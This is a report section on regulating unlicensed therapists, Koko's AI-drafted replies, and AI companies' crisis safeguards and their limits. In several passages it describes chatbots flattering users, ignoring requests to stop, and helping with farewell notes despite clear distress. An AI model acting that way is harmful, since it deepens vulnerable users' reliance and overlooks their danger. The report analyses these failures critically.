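Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Database of unlicensed psychotherapists*, people without a licence had to register with the state if psychotherapy was their main practice or if they offered it to the public for pay. They had to disclose their qualifications, methods, years of experience and any criminal convictions, and the public could inspect the register. They also had to pass an examination on the law, which did not test their skill as therapists.

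Colorado's register solved Minnesota's problem of not knowing who was practising. Clients could look up a therapist and learn that they had little training, but those who didn't might take the word "registered" as a sign of official approval. In 2020 Colorado changed the title from "registered psychotherapist" to "unlicensed psychotherapist", according to the Colorado Division of Professions and Occupations' *New Law Affects Registered Psychotherapists*. The statute also forbids people on the register from using their listing to claim that they are licensed, certified, clinical or state-approved.

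The same reform closed Colorado's register of unlicensed psychotherapists to new applicants. Anyone who had registered before 14 July 2020 could renew and keep practising, so some may still be seeing clients decades from now.

### Voluntary registers and coaching

In the UK, anyone can call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist, although the law protects some related titles, such as clinical psychologist and art therapist. Professional associations run voluntary registers of counsellors and psychotherapists, and a public body, the Professional Standards Authority, accredits registers that meet its standards. An association can require training, hear complaints and expel members, but an expelled member can keep seeing clients under the same title. Expulsion therefore protects only clients who check the registers.

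Coaches usually face no specific rules, although general laws on fraud, misleading advertising and negligence still apply to them. The difference between a coach and a therapist can be mostly a matter of labelling. The Minnesota office examined people who called themselves a "relationship coach" and a "coach for troubled teens", and concluded that their work met the state's definition of mental health practice. The office had authority over them because that definition depended on what a person did, regardless of job title. The repeal removed both the definition and the office.

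| Model | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Remedy | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicaid peer support | A service bills Medicaid for peer support | Training, certification, supervision, a place in the client's care plan | State Medicaid and certifying bodies | Loss of funding or certification | Misses peers with other funding, and standards vary by state |
| Australia's National Code | Giving a health service outside the national registration scheme | Safe and honest practice, display of the code | State and territory complaints bodies | Temporary or lasting ban | Usually acts after a complaint |
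| Minnesota, 1991–2009 | Paid mental health services without a licence | Signed bill of rights, rules of conduct | A state office | Suspension, ban or penalty of up to $10,000 per violation | Nobody knew how many people it covered |
| Colorado, closed to newcomers since 2020 | Psychotherapy as a main practice, or offered to the public for pay | Registration, disclosure, an exam on the law | A state board | Discipline, and penalties for practising unregistered | No test of competence |
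| UK accredited registers | The practitioner chooses to join | The association's standards | The association | Expulsion | An expelled member can still practise |
| Coaching | None specific to coaching | General law only | Consumer regulators and courts | Fines or damages | Nobody checks competence |

### Koko's test of AI-assisted replies

Koko is a non-profit online service where people ask for emotional support and other users write back. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that Koko had let some of these helpers use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft their replies. The test covered about 30,000 messages and 4,000 people. Gizmodo reported that helpers could edit a draft, send it unchanged or reject it.

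People rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those helpers wrote alone, and response times halved, according to Morris's thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*. The ratings don't show what GPT-3 could have done by itself, because helpers could discard its worst drafts. They also measure how much people liked a message, which may have little to do with how they felt a week later. Koko stopped the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo.

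Many people were angry about the lack of consent. Critics said Koko should have obtained informed consent from people seeking counselling, Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*. The messages were labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). But the label didn't explain what the bot had done, and the only way to opt out was to leave the message unread. Leslie Wolf, a law professor who teaches research ethics, was worried by how little Koko had told people. Art Caplan, a medical ethicist, thought the episode was a good way to "set back the use of AI in mental health", as *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns* reports.

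None of the six models fits this case well. The helpers weren't billing Medicaid, charging clients or calling themselves psychotherapists. Australia's code might conceivably cover a volunteer who does this kind of work, but banning one helper wouldn't stop the others from using the feature, which Koko had offered to all of them.

Koko also reversed the usual direction of supervision by having a lay helper oversee the software, whereas on the Friendship Bench a professional oversees a lay worker. A tired helper could easily approve a fluent, ready-made reply without much thought. Even so, Koko's software had more human oversight than Ruth's assistant has on an ordinary evening.

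### What would work for software?

Rules of conduct should transfer to chatbots fairly easily, because they concern how a helper treats a client. Minnesota's ban on seductive talk would make sense for a chatbot, and several chatbots in the delusion logs described earlier would probably have broken it. Its rule against careless disregard for safety, which did not require proof of injury, would also make sense. A company could also build in a manual and a duty to recommend licensed help. A narrow scope is harder to require, because the appeal of general assistants is that they help with almost anything.

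Disclosure is less promising. Minnesota's form came before the first session, which Ruth never had. She opened an account to get help with ordinary tasks, and a notice about mental health that day would have meant little to her by July. Many of the triggers for regulation also fit poorly, because psychotherapy isn't a general assistant's main practice and its maker doesn't offer the assistant as therapy. South Australia's test suits Ruth's situation better because it depends partly on what a reasonable client could believe they were receiving.

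Complaints about chatbots would be useful, but no office could investigate every one, as Minnesota's did. If one in a thousand of the estimated million-plus people who show suicidal intent to OpenAI's chatbots each week complained, a regulator would receive over 1,000 complaints a week, about as many as the Minnesota office received in 18 years. The regulator would have to look for patterns across complaints and test the product. That might work better for software than for people, because a fault in one user's conversation may well be present in everyone else's.

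Withdrawing a popular AI assistant would cut off millions of people, some of whom have nobody else to talk to, whereas banning a counsellor disrupts care for perhaps a few dozen clients. Instead of a ban, it would often be more sensible for a regulator to order that one feature be switched off or an earlier version restored. Minnesota could likewise put conditions on a practitioner instead of ending their practice.

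Any order concerning an AI model would have to bind the company that makes it. Minnesota's mental health law allowed discipline "only against the individual practitioner", and the Minnesota Department of Health's *Unlicensed Complementary and Alternative Health Care Practice* still tells complementary practitioners that they are responsible for their own conduct even if their organisation's policies conflict with the law. Individual responsibility makes sense for people, who can refuse a bad instruction and have a livelihood to lose, but a model has no livelihood, and its maker decides how to train it and when to replace it. The New South Wales power over whole clinics is a better precedent for AI.

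Certification would need to change too. A peer worker's skills are unlikely to decline suddenly, so a state can certify someone and check again in a few years. A company can replace a model for every user in a day, and the new one may be worse, as GPT-5.1 was on the suicide and self-harm prompts described earlier. A certificate would therefore have to apply to a particular version and lapse when the company made a substantial change. But a company can also fix a fault for every user at once, which nobody could do with thousands of lay counsellors.

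Other parts of lay care depend on the helper being a person. Friendship Bench clients valued workers who had the same social and economic problems as they did, and a peer worker can speak about illness from experience. Supervision also relies on the worker's judgement, because a worker who feels uneasy about a client can raise it without being asked. Software can review far more conversations than a supervisor, but it may miss dangers its designers didn't anticipate. The bench is also outside a clinic, so a worker who can't handle a problem alone can walk inside and find a nurse.

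## What do AI companies do when a user is in danger, and does it work?

General AI assistants have no clinical staff to call when a user is in danger, so AI companies have built other ways to bring in a human, including banners that list crisis lines and alerts to parents or friends. The companies publish a fair amount about how these systems work but very little about what happens to those users.

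### How many users may be in danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. It estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but gives no new percentages. If the earlier percentages still applied, they would correspond to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

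OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside experts to review them, and estimated how much of its traffic matched. It calls this an initial analysis that could change materially. Conversations this rare are hard to count accurately. If the system wrongly matched one in a thousand of the users who showed no such signs, a true figure of 0.15% would come out as 0.25%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but gives no error rate for its count. The count could also be too low, because the figure for users covers only explicit signs, and Ruth's remark about the autumn probably wouldn't qualify.

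### The assistant's own reply

The assistant's reply is the first thing a user in danger sees, and OpenAI has tried to improve it. The company estimated that its October 2025 update cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who compared models on difficult conversations of this kind found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion.

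A later change is more relevant to Ruth, whose worrying remarks are spread over months. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so that could mean going from 20 safe replies in a hundred to 28, or from 65 to 90.

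### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a feature that can alert someone they know (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). To use it, Ruth would have to nominate one adult in her settings. If she chose her sister, her sister would have a week to accept the invitation.

From then on, automated systems would look for signs that Ruth was talking about suicide in a way that raised a serious safety concern. If they found any, ChatGPT would tell Ruth that it might notify her sister, and suggest ways to start a conversation with her. A small team of trained reviewers would then read the exchange, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers were also concerned, her sister would receive a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It would say that suicide had come up in a potentially concerning way and ask her to check in, without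 including any of the conversation.

The warning to Ruth means that nobody contacts her sister behind her back, but it also lets her remove her sister from the settings or choose her words more carefully. Leaving out the transcript keeps what Ruth said private, though her sister then has to guess how bad things are. Her sister may also be asleep. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe and that the feature is not an emergency service. A 988 centre that sends emergency responders has to confirm that they reached the caller, but Trusted Contact has no equivalent step.

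The feature does nothing for people who haven't enrolled, and many may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked the voice version of ChatGPT about it, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI also doesn't enable it in shared business or education workspaces, so Ruth couldn't have used it on that kind of work account.

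Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was less sure that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone about such thoughts. She said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Ruth has this difficulty, because the obvious person for her to nominate is the sister she thinks she is burdening. Trusted Contact therefore seems better suited to people who already talk about their suicidal thoughts than to those who hide them.

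### Banners, parents and the police

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a start-up that directs users to crisis support, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ChatGPT shows local helplines that users can contact with one click, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. Anthropic uses a small AI model, called a classifier, that scans conversations in Claude for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner when it detects them. The banner also appears for fiction centred on these subjects.

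According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. This spares someone writing a novel from repeated interruptions, but a person's state of mind can get much worse in two hours. By contrast, Jones Bell and Richardson's *An update on our mental health work* (2026) describes a one-touch panel in Google's Gemini for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line, an option that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Claude's banner can also offer a five-minute safety plan from Koko, the non-profit that once let its helpers draft replies with GPT-3.

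None of these is a live transfer, so the user has to press the button, wait, and explain everything to a stranger. Anthropic sends helplines nothing from the conversation, which protects Ruth's privacy but means she has to describe the past four months from the beginning. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed the main companies' practices in early 2026 for *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, and knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to human support.

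Some companies alert parents when a teenager shows signs of distress. OpenAI does so after human review if the distress seems acute, but only if the parent has linked accounts and hasn't opted out. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced similar alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported that Character.AI had begun sending parents a weekly summary of their teenager's activity. Seven months later, the company announced a ban on under-18s, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. An age limit makes sense for a product that nobody has shown to be safe for children, but if a 15-year-old lies about their age, the company has no linked parent to alert.

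The companies differ most on whether to call the emergency services. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company notifies police about imminent and credible threats to other people, but guides users at risk of self-harm towards support. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month, it said it was working out how to contact emergency services for teenage users if a life was in danger and no parent could be reached.

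Meta is building a system to alert emergency services about adults and teenagers who appear to be at imminent risk of suicide. It cites its experience with Facebook and Instagram, which led to more than 19,000 such alerts worldwide in 2025. Meta doesn't report how many of those people were in danger or what happened when responders visited them. Social media posts also differ from private conversations, since people who post about suicide may hope a friend will respond, but may choose to tell an assistant because they expect that nobody will be sent to their home.

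| Company | Crisis help shown to the user | Alert to someone they know | Emergency services for suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One-click local helplines | Linked parent, or one contact chosen by an adult | Not used as of August 2025, with a process for teenagers in development |
| Anthropic | Dismissible banner, helplines and a safety plan | None described, adults only | None described |
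| Google | One-touch panel that stays visible | None described | None described |
| Meta | Helplines | Supervising parents | In development for adults and teenagers |
| Character.AI | Helplines and Koko's tools | Weekly activity summary for parents, begun before the ban on under-18s | None described |

### Why most alarms can be false

All these systems depend on a detector, and even an accurate one will raise many false alarms when few users are in danger. Accuracy has two measures: sensitivity, the share of at-risk users the detector flags, and specificity, the share of other users it does not flag.

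The companies don't publish the sensitivity or specificity of their live detection systems, so the rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose 0.15% of one million users, or 1,500 people, are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of the people it flags are at risk.

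| Result per million users | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk, flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People at risk, missed | 150 | 150 |
| Other people, flagged by mistake | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 57% |

Human review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms in the first column and keep 90% of the true ones. That leaves 1,215 true alerts and about 999 false ones, so about 55% are true. But the reviewers have also dismissed alerts about 135 people who were at risk, which brings the total missed to 285.

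Review also takes staff. At five minutes each, checking the 11,335 flags in the first column would take about 24 reviewers working full-time for a week. For 900 million users, it would take more than 21,000. OpenAI describes its team as small. A small team could keep up if few people have enrolled in the alerts, or if the detector passes on only the clearest cases and so misses more of the less clear ones.

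The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary banner only briefly irritates a user, so it makes sense for Anthropic to prefer showing too many. A mistaken message to a parent can frighten the family and lead a teenager to stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI still prefers unnecessary alerts to missed emergencies, according to HLTH (2025), and Meta will alert a parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. A mistaken police visit is more dangerous, particularly for people from groups that have reason to fear the police. Someone may die if a case is missed, but a detector set to catch nearly everyone in danger shouldn't be allowed to send an officer on its own.

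Most people whom an alert correctly identifies as being at high risk of suicide would have survived without it, though many of them still need help. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### Could crisis lines take the extra calls?

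If live transfers became common, crisis lines would have to handle the extra contacts. At the same 0.15% rate, an assistant with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 users at risk each week. If one in ten accepted a transfer, crisis lines would receive 15,000 more contacts a week.

If all of those users were American, the extra contacts would be a noticeable but manageable addition to 988's work. The line averaged a little over 110,000 contacts a week in its first three years, based on GAO's total, and the government expects about 212,000 a week in 2027, to which the transfers would add about 7%. But many people who have been typing to an assistant would probably text a counsellor, and 988's waits have been longest for texts. On the same assumptions, an assistant with 900 million users would produce 135,000 transfers a week, spread across countries whose crisis lines may be much smaller.

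Each 988 contact is expected to cost about $49 in federal money in 2027, so 15,000 extra contacts a week would cost about $38 million a year. Google's charitable arm has promised crisis lines around the world $30 million over three years, according to Jones Bell and Richardson. If all of that went to the extra 988 contacts in this example, it would cover about a quarter of their cost over the three years. Google is also giving $4 million to expand its work with ReflexAI, which trains helpers using simulated conversations.

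SAMHSA (2026) awarded Vibrant $255 million in May to run 988. The AI companies pay ThroughLine to direct people to helplines, but their announcements don't mention paying more as they send more people. For now, taxpayers and donors cover most of the cost of a successful referral.

Charging companies for each referral would give them a reason to refer fewer people, even if it seems fair. A fee based on their total number of users would avoid that problem, but a company with careful safeguards would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

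Crisis services also have some influence over AI products. Common Sense Media's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* announced that the text line would help set standards for how AI products respond to self-harm and suicidality. The standards could improve referrals to crisis services, but they wouldn't fund the staff who respond to them.

### Do people follow a referral?

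A crisis number helps only if the person uses it and somebody answers. The companies describe their crisis-line buttons in detail but don't say how many people press them, how many get through, or how those people are a week later. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether showing a number works. Search engines have displayed crisis numbers for more than a decade, but people don't usually confide in a search engine for months, as they may with a chatbot.

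The closest evidence comes from clinics. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, which found that a "warm handoff" was significantly more effective than an electronic referral. In a warm handoff, a provider personally connects the patient with the next service. The benefit may not be as large for chatbot users, because a chatbot is not a clinician and not all of those patients were suicidal. The result is still a reason to test live transfers against banners. Saltz and Leibowicz also argue that an assistant can do harm by showing a phone number and then ending the conversation, because the person may feel abandoned.

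Monitoring could discourage people from speaking openly. According to the primer, many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will, and many Americans have the same fear about 988. Some of them would probably be guarded with an assistant that might alert a relative or the police, but there is little direct evidence on the size of this effect.

Meta's plan could provide some evidence if the company recorded how often users mentioned suicide before and after it began contacting emergency services. A drop would be hard to interpret because it could mean that fewer users were in danger or that more were hiding it. To tell which, researchers would also need to ask users what they had held back and whether they had told anyone else.

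### Which claims can outsiders check?

Outsiders can test how a model replies. Transluce, a non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the models were getting better at identifying suicide risk, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. This fits the earlier finding that assistants miss warning signs while doing everyday tasks. Transluce worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make its simulations more realistic, so it was not fully independent of the companies it was evaluating.

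Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to check because it has released Petri, a free tool anyone can use to compare how sycophantic different models are. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude and found that it showed crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single high-risk messages in its suicide and self-harm tests. In longer scenarios, the rate was only 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the consumer app, so users may have seen somewhat different results. Outsiders can't repeat them exactly because the tests use Anthropic's internal scenarios and conversations that users shared with the company.

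Anyone with an account can check whether a feature appears when it should. In tests for Crisis Now, ChatGPT's text version offered mental health resources in a situation where its voice version did not, and Character.AI's resources took several clicks to reach. A company could fix such faults quickly once someone reported them.

OpenAI's 0.15% figure is much harder to verify, because nobody outside the company can count its users' conversations. Its one-hour review target and the "good adoption" of Trusted Contact are also hard to verify. OpenAI could publish how many people have enrolled and how long reviews take without revealing anything about individual users. It would have to follow up with the contacts to learn how many alerts were mistaken and whether anyone reached the person in time.

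## What can be asked of users, families and clinicians?

The companies' safeguards leave much for other people to do. A user has to press the button or nominate a contact, a parent has to link accounts, and a therapist has to find out that the patient talks to an AI assistant. Knowing about the risks helps with some of this, but it helps less if someone has nowhere else to go.

### Eighteen people who came to rely on an assistant

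Over six months, Vecchione and colleagues studied how 18 US adults who already used AI at least once a week for their mental or emotional health tried to protect themselves. The researchers recruited them through flyers, a TikTok video and community networks. Users of purpose-built chatbots were eligible, but all 18 participants used general assistants. Each gave a long interview. Eight then kept a diary for four weeks, seven took part in focus groups, and eight gave an exit interview about what had changed.

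Most participants had started with work, study or planning, and drifted into personal matters so gradually that many didn't notice. One realised only when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours, and in some the chatbot was open in the background while the person cooked or worked.

Several participants had lost therapy or couldn't afford it. One could not pay $200, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had friends but, like Ruth, didn't want to wear them out. One said of confiding in a bot, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through".

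Participants knew many of the risks. They called the assistant's flattery "glazing", and many had written standing instructions against it. They asked for counterarguments, compared answers from different chatbots and limited their sessions. A few used temporary chats, or chose Claude because they trusted its privacy terms more than ChatGPT's.

These safeguards took constant effort because the assistants slipped back into agreeing, and some kept the conversation going after the user had told them to stop. One woman knew that hers would validate whatever she said, but thought she could easily have been "sucked into some of that" at a worse time in her life. Its questions once made her spiral, and she recovered after talking to a human therapist, but several of the other users didn't have one.

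A study of eighteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is, or whether asking for counterarguments prevents harm. People who answer an advertisement about AI and emotional health are probably more reflective than most users, and keeping a diary may have made them more so. The researchers also screened out anyone in acute distress, and they acknowledge starting from the view that existing AI governance was inadequate. But the way participants were selected makes it more worrying that they struggled to keep their safeguards going, because someone in crisis will probably manage less.

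That limits what anyone can reasonably ask of users. Refoua and colleagues offer a checklist that includes removing names from messages, verifying medical claims with a reliable human source, and asking whether the chat is replacing a conversation with a friend or therapist. A June 2026 guide for patients recommends limiting use so it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Most people can do these things on an ordinary day. In July, Ruth might admit that the chat is replacing such a conversation and still open the assistant that night, because the clinic hasn't called and she believes her sister is tired of her.

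### What a notice can change

Refoua and colleagues also want every general assistant to prominently state that it is not a mental health professional. Vecchione and colleagues doubt that such notices do much, because their participants lacked options more than information. Ruth, who is on a waiting list for a therapist, already knows that her assistant is software and not a therapist.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot notices in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o they had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout saying "This chatbot is AI, not human." Others saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for some of these the banner added that such agreement had harmed people's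 relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less (d = 0.16 to 0.18 on a measure of moral trust) and made them less keen to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right or more willing to repair the conflict, and people felt just as understood and cared for. The warnings may still have slightly reduced how right people felt, since the results are compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

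Each person had one short conversation about a dispute, which is very different from four months of distress. But it is fairly similar to the exchange in which Ruth's assistant agreed that she should give her sister some space. Judging by these results, a banner might have lowered Ruth's opinion of the assistant without making her more likely to ring her sister.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. They asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and similar problems. Half the students read that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that they should contact professionals if their distress became severe. Among students who saw no privacy message, this warning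 lowered the self-rated risk of overreliance from 3.10 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and raised the intention to seek professional help from 3.34 to 3.77.

Those are sizeable differences, but the students were predicting how they would act in a story, moments after reading what they ought to do. None of them used a chatbot or tried to book an appointment. For medical questions, *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to get a second opinion. Even training may not be enough. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians who had taken an AI literacy course were still misled by subtly wrong recommendations.

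### When a reminder might hurt

Some laws require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could make an isolated person feel more alone. They also suggest that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent.

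Nobody has yet shown that reminders cause this distress, but some users clearly feel it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one user wrote, without a banner to remind them, that they were sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

The idea that people open up more to a machine is less certain. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants disclosed more, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. People who seek out a chatbot in private may still open up more to a machine, if they are the ones who most fear being judged. The experiment also gives a good reason to keep the basic notice for the sake of honesty, even if the notice does little for safety. A company that let users think they were talking to a human could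 get them to share things they would otherwise have kept private.

A notice could be more useful where users don't already know the facts. Vecchione's participants varied widely in how well they understood what happens to their conversations. Courts can subpoena these conversations, and some companies use them to train models. Knowing more didn't reliably lead people to protect themselves, partly because they could use only the settings the company gave them. A privacy notice would therefore help most if it came with a control, such as a button that stops the company from keeping the chat. Similarly, "this is not a therapist" might help more if shown with a service that could see the person this week. Researchers have not yet tested either combination with people in distress.

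### Parents and a teenager's privacy

Nearly two-thirds of young people who seek mental health advice from AI tell no one, so most of their parents don't know there is anything to respond to. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) recommends that parents learn about the products and talk openly about them at home. It lists sleep changes, social withdrawal and talk of an AI friend as reasons to look into a child's chatbot use, and advises parents to take any concerns to a doctor or mental health professional. Many teenagers who have never used a chatbot also sleep badly or withdraw, so these signs are better treated as reasons to start a conversation than as evidence of what is wrong.

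Parental controls are meant to let parents see what their children won't tell them, but the Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only outlet that feels private to a young person who has no trusted adult or whose home is unsafe. It also cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person.

Suppose a 15-year-old boy has told an assistant that he is gay and afraid of his father. An alert sent only when his life seems to be in danger would usually reveal little about him. A weekly summary might expose him, depending on its detail, and a full transcript would. Seeing more might help his parents spot trouble sooner, but it would also give him more reason to stop confiding in the assistant or to open a secret account. If the company told him beforehand what would trigger an alert and what his parents would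 read, he could at least decide what to say. It could also let him name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, much as adults can with Trusted Contact.

Linked accounts also work only if a parent knows about the feature and a teenager agrees to use it. The families who do this may be the ones who already talk to each other. A company that relies mainly on parental controls to protect teenagers is likely to miss many of those with the least support at home.

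Age checks involve a similar trade-off. In a survey of psychiatrists by the American Psychiatric Association (2026), 78% supported age restrictions for AI chatbots and 83% supported stronger data privacy. These aims can conflict because asking for a date of birth is private but easy to get around, while a more reliable check usually means collecting an identity document, scanning a face or analysing how someone uses the product.

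If a company uses an age check to turn on extra safeguards, an adult mistaken for a teenager loses a few features, but using the check to shut teenagers out will take away the only help some of them have. Only about 8% of the English pupils who had used AI for support had used nothing else. Some of them may be better off without it, but a ban doesn't provide them with other help.

### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

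The American Psychological Association wants clinicians to bring up AI without waiting for the patient to mention it. They should discuss how the patient's use fits the treatment plan, help set limits on it, and explain what is unsafe to share. For example, a socially anxious patient might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, provided they then try them with people.

Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) reports that Shaddy Saba and William Weeks, writing in JAMA Psychiatry, advise clinicians to ask about AI use without judging and as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol. Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that patients may tell a chatbot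 things they hide from a therapist for fear of judgement, which could include suicidal thoughts.

Asking only whether a patient uses a chatbot isn't enough. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) suggests asking how often and at what hours they use it, which topics keep coming back, how they feel afterwards, and whether it has replaced anything. Asked that last question, Ruth might have said that she had stopped calling her sister. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that in some reported cases the patient had disclosed using a chatbot but not what they told it. When someone is developing a delusion, the content of those conversations may be the most important evidence a psychiatrist could have.

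Saba hopes patients will bring these conversations to therapy. That could be valuable, but a person who writes every night soon produces more than a therapist can read, and may start writing with the therapist in mind. It would be more practical for the patient and therapist to choose one or two exchanges together.

Professional guidance is much clearer about asking patients about their AI use than about what to record afterwards. Clinicians ordinarily record anything relevant to a patient's safety or treatment. Noting which assistant Ruth used and how often would let the next clinician see whether her reliance was growing. Copying her conversations into the file would expose far more of her private life to anyone who later obtained it, so a short note on how she uses the assistant and any safety concern seems the better compromise.

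Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists in a 2026 survey had patients who used AI. According to the American Psychological Association, 97% of the psychologists surveyed thought chatbots might inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs. Clinicians' training may not have kept up with their patients' use of AI. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, 80% of respondents were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lacked adequate training in AI.

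Following this advice is also still voluntary. As of September 2026, the American Psychological Association had issued an advisory and a guidance document on AI but no formal guidelines, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the Association. Some official guidance instead covers therapists' own use of AI, such as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025).

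### Recommending an assistant to someone who is waiting

Suppose in March, Ruth's doctor had referred her for therapy and added that she could try ChatGPT in the meantime. The American Psychological Association accepts that a chatbot may support "an ongoing therapeutic relationship" but not replace one. Ruth had no therapist yet, so there was no relationship for the chatbot to support.

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group says a clinician could assess a patient and recommend a digital tool that uses AI, with clear guidance and monitoring. The group doesn't settle who would do the monitoring between a referral and a first appointment. The referring doctor may think the clinic has taken over, while the clinic may not regard the person as its patient until it sees them. A protocol described by Refoua and colleagues would have a therapist rule out active psychosis beforehand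 and then mediate everything the AI produces, which nobody can do for someone using AI alone at home at night.

It is also unclear what the doctor would be recommending. The better trials tested purpose-built chatbots supervised by staff, and the trial of ordinary ChatGPT excluded people in psychiatric treatment. The company might replace the model between March and July without the doctor knowing. A casual suggestion from a doctor can also sound like an endorsement. Ruth might think the assistant was part of her care and see less reason to ring the surgery when she got worse.

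Saying nothing has drawbacks too, because many patients will use an assistant anyway and could do so more safely with some advice. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* advises clinicians to start by asking what the patient wants from the tool, and to find out whether it supplements or replaces professional care. Wallace, in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, raises the harder problem of when knowing about a client's AI use becomes professional involvement in it. Explaining the risks to someone who already uses an assistant seems a smaller step than suggesting one to someone who doesn't, but clinicians haven't agreed where to draw the line between the two.

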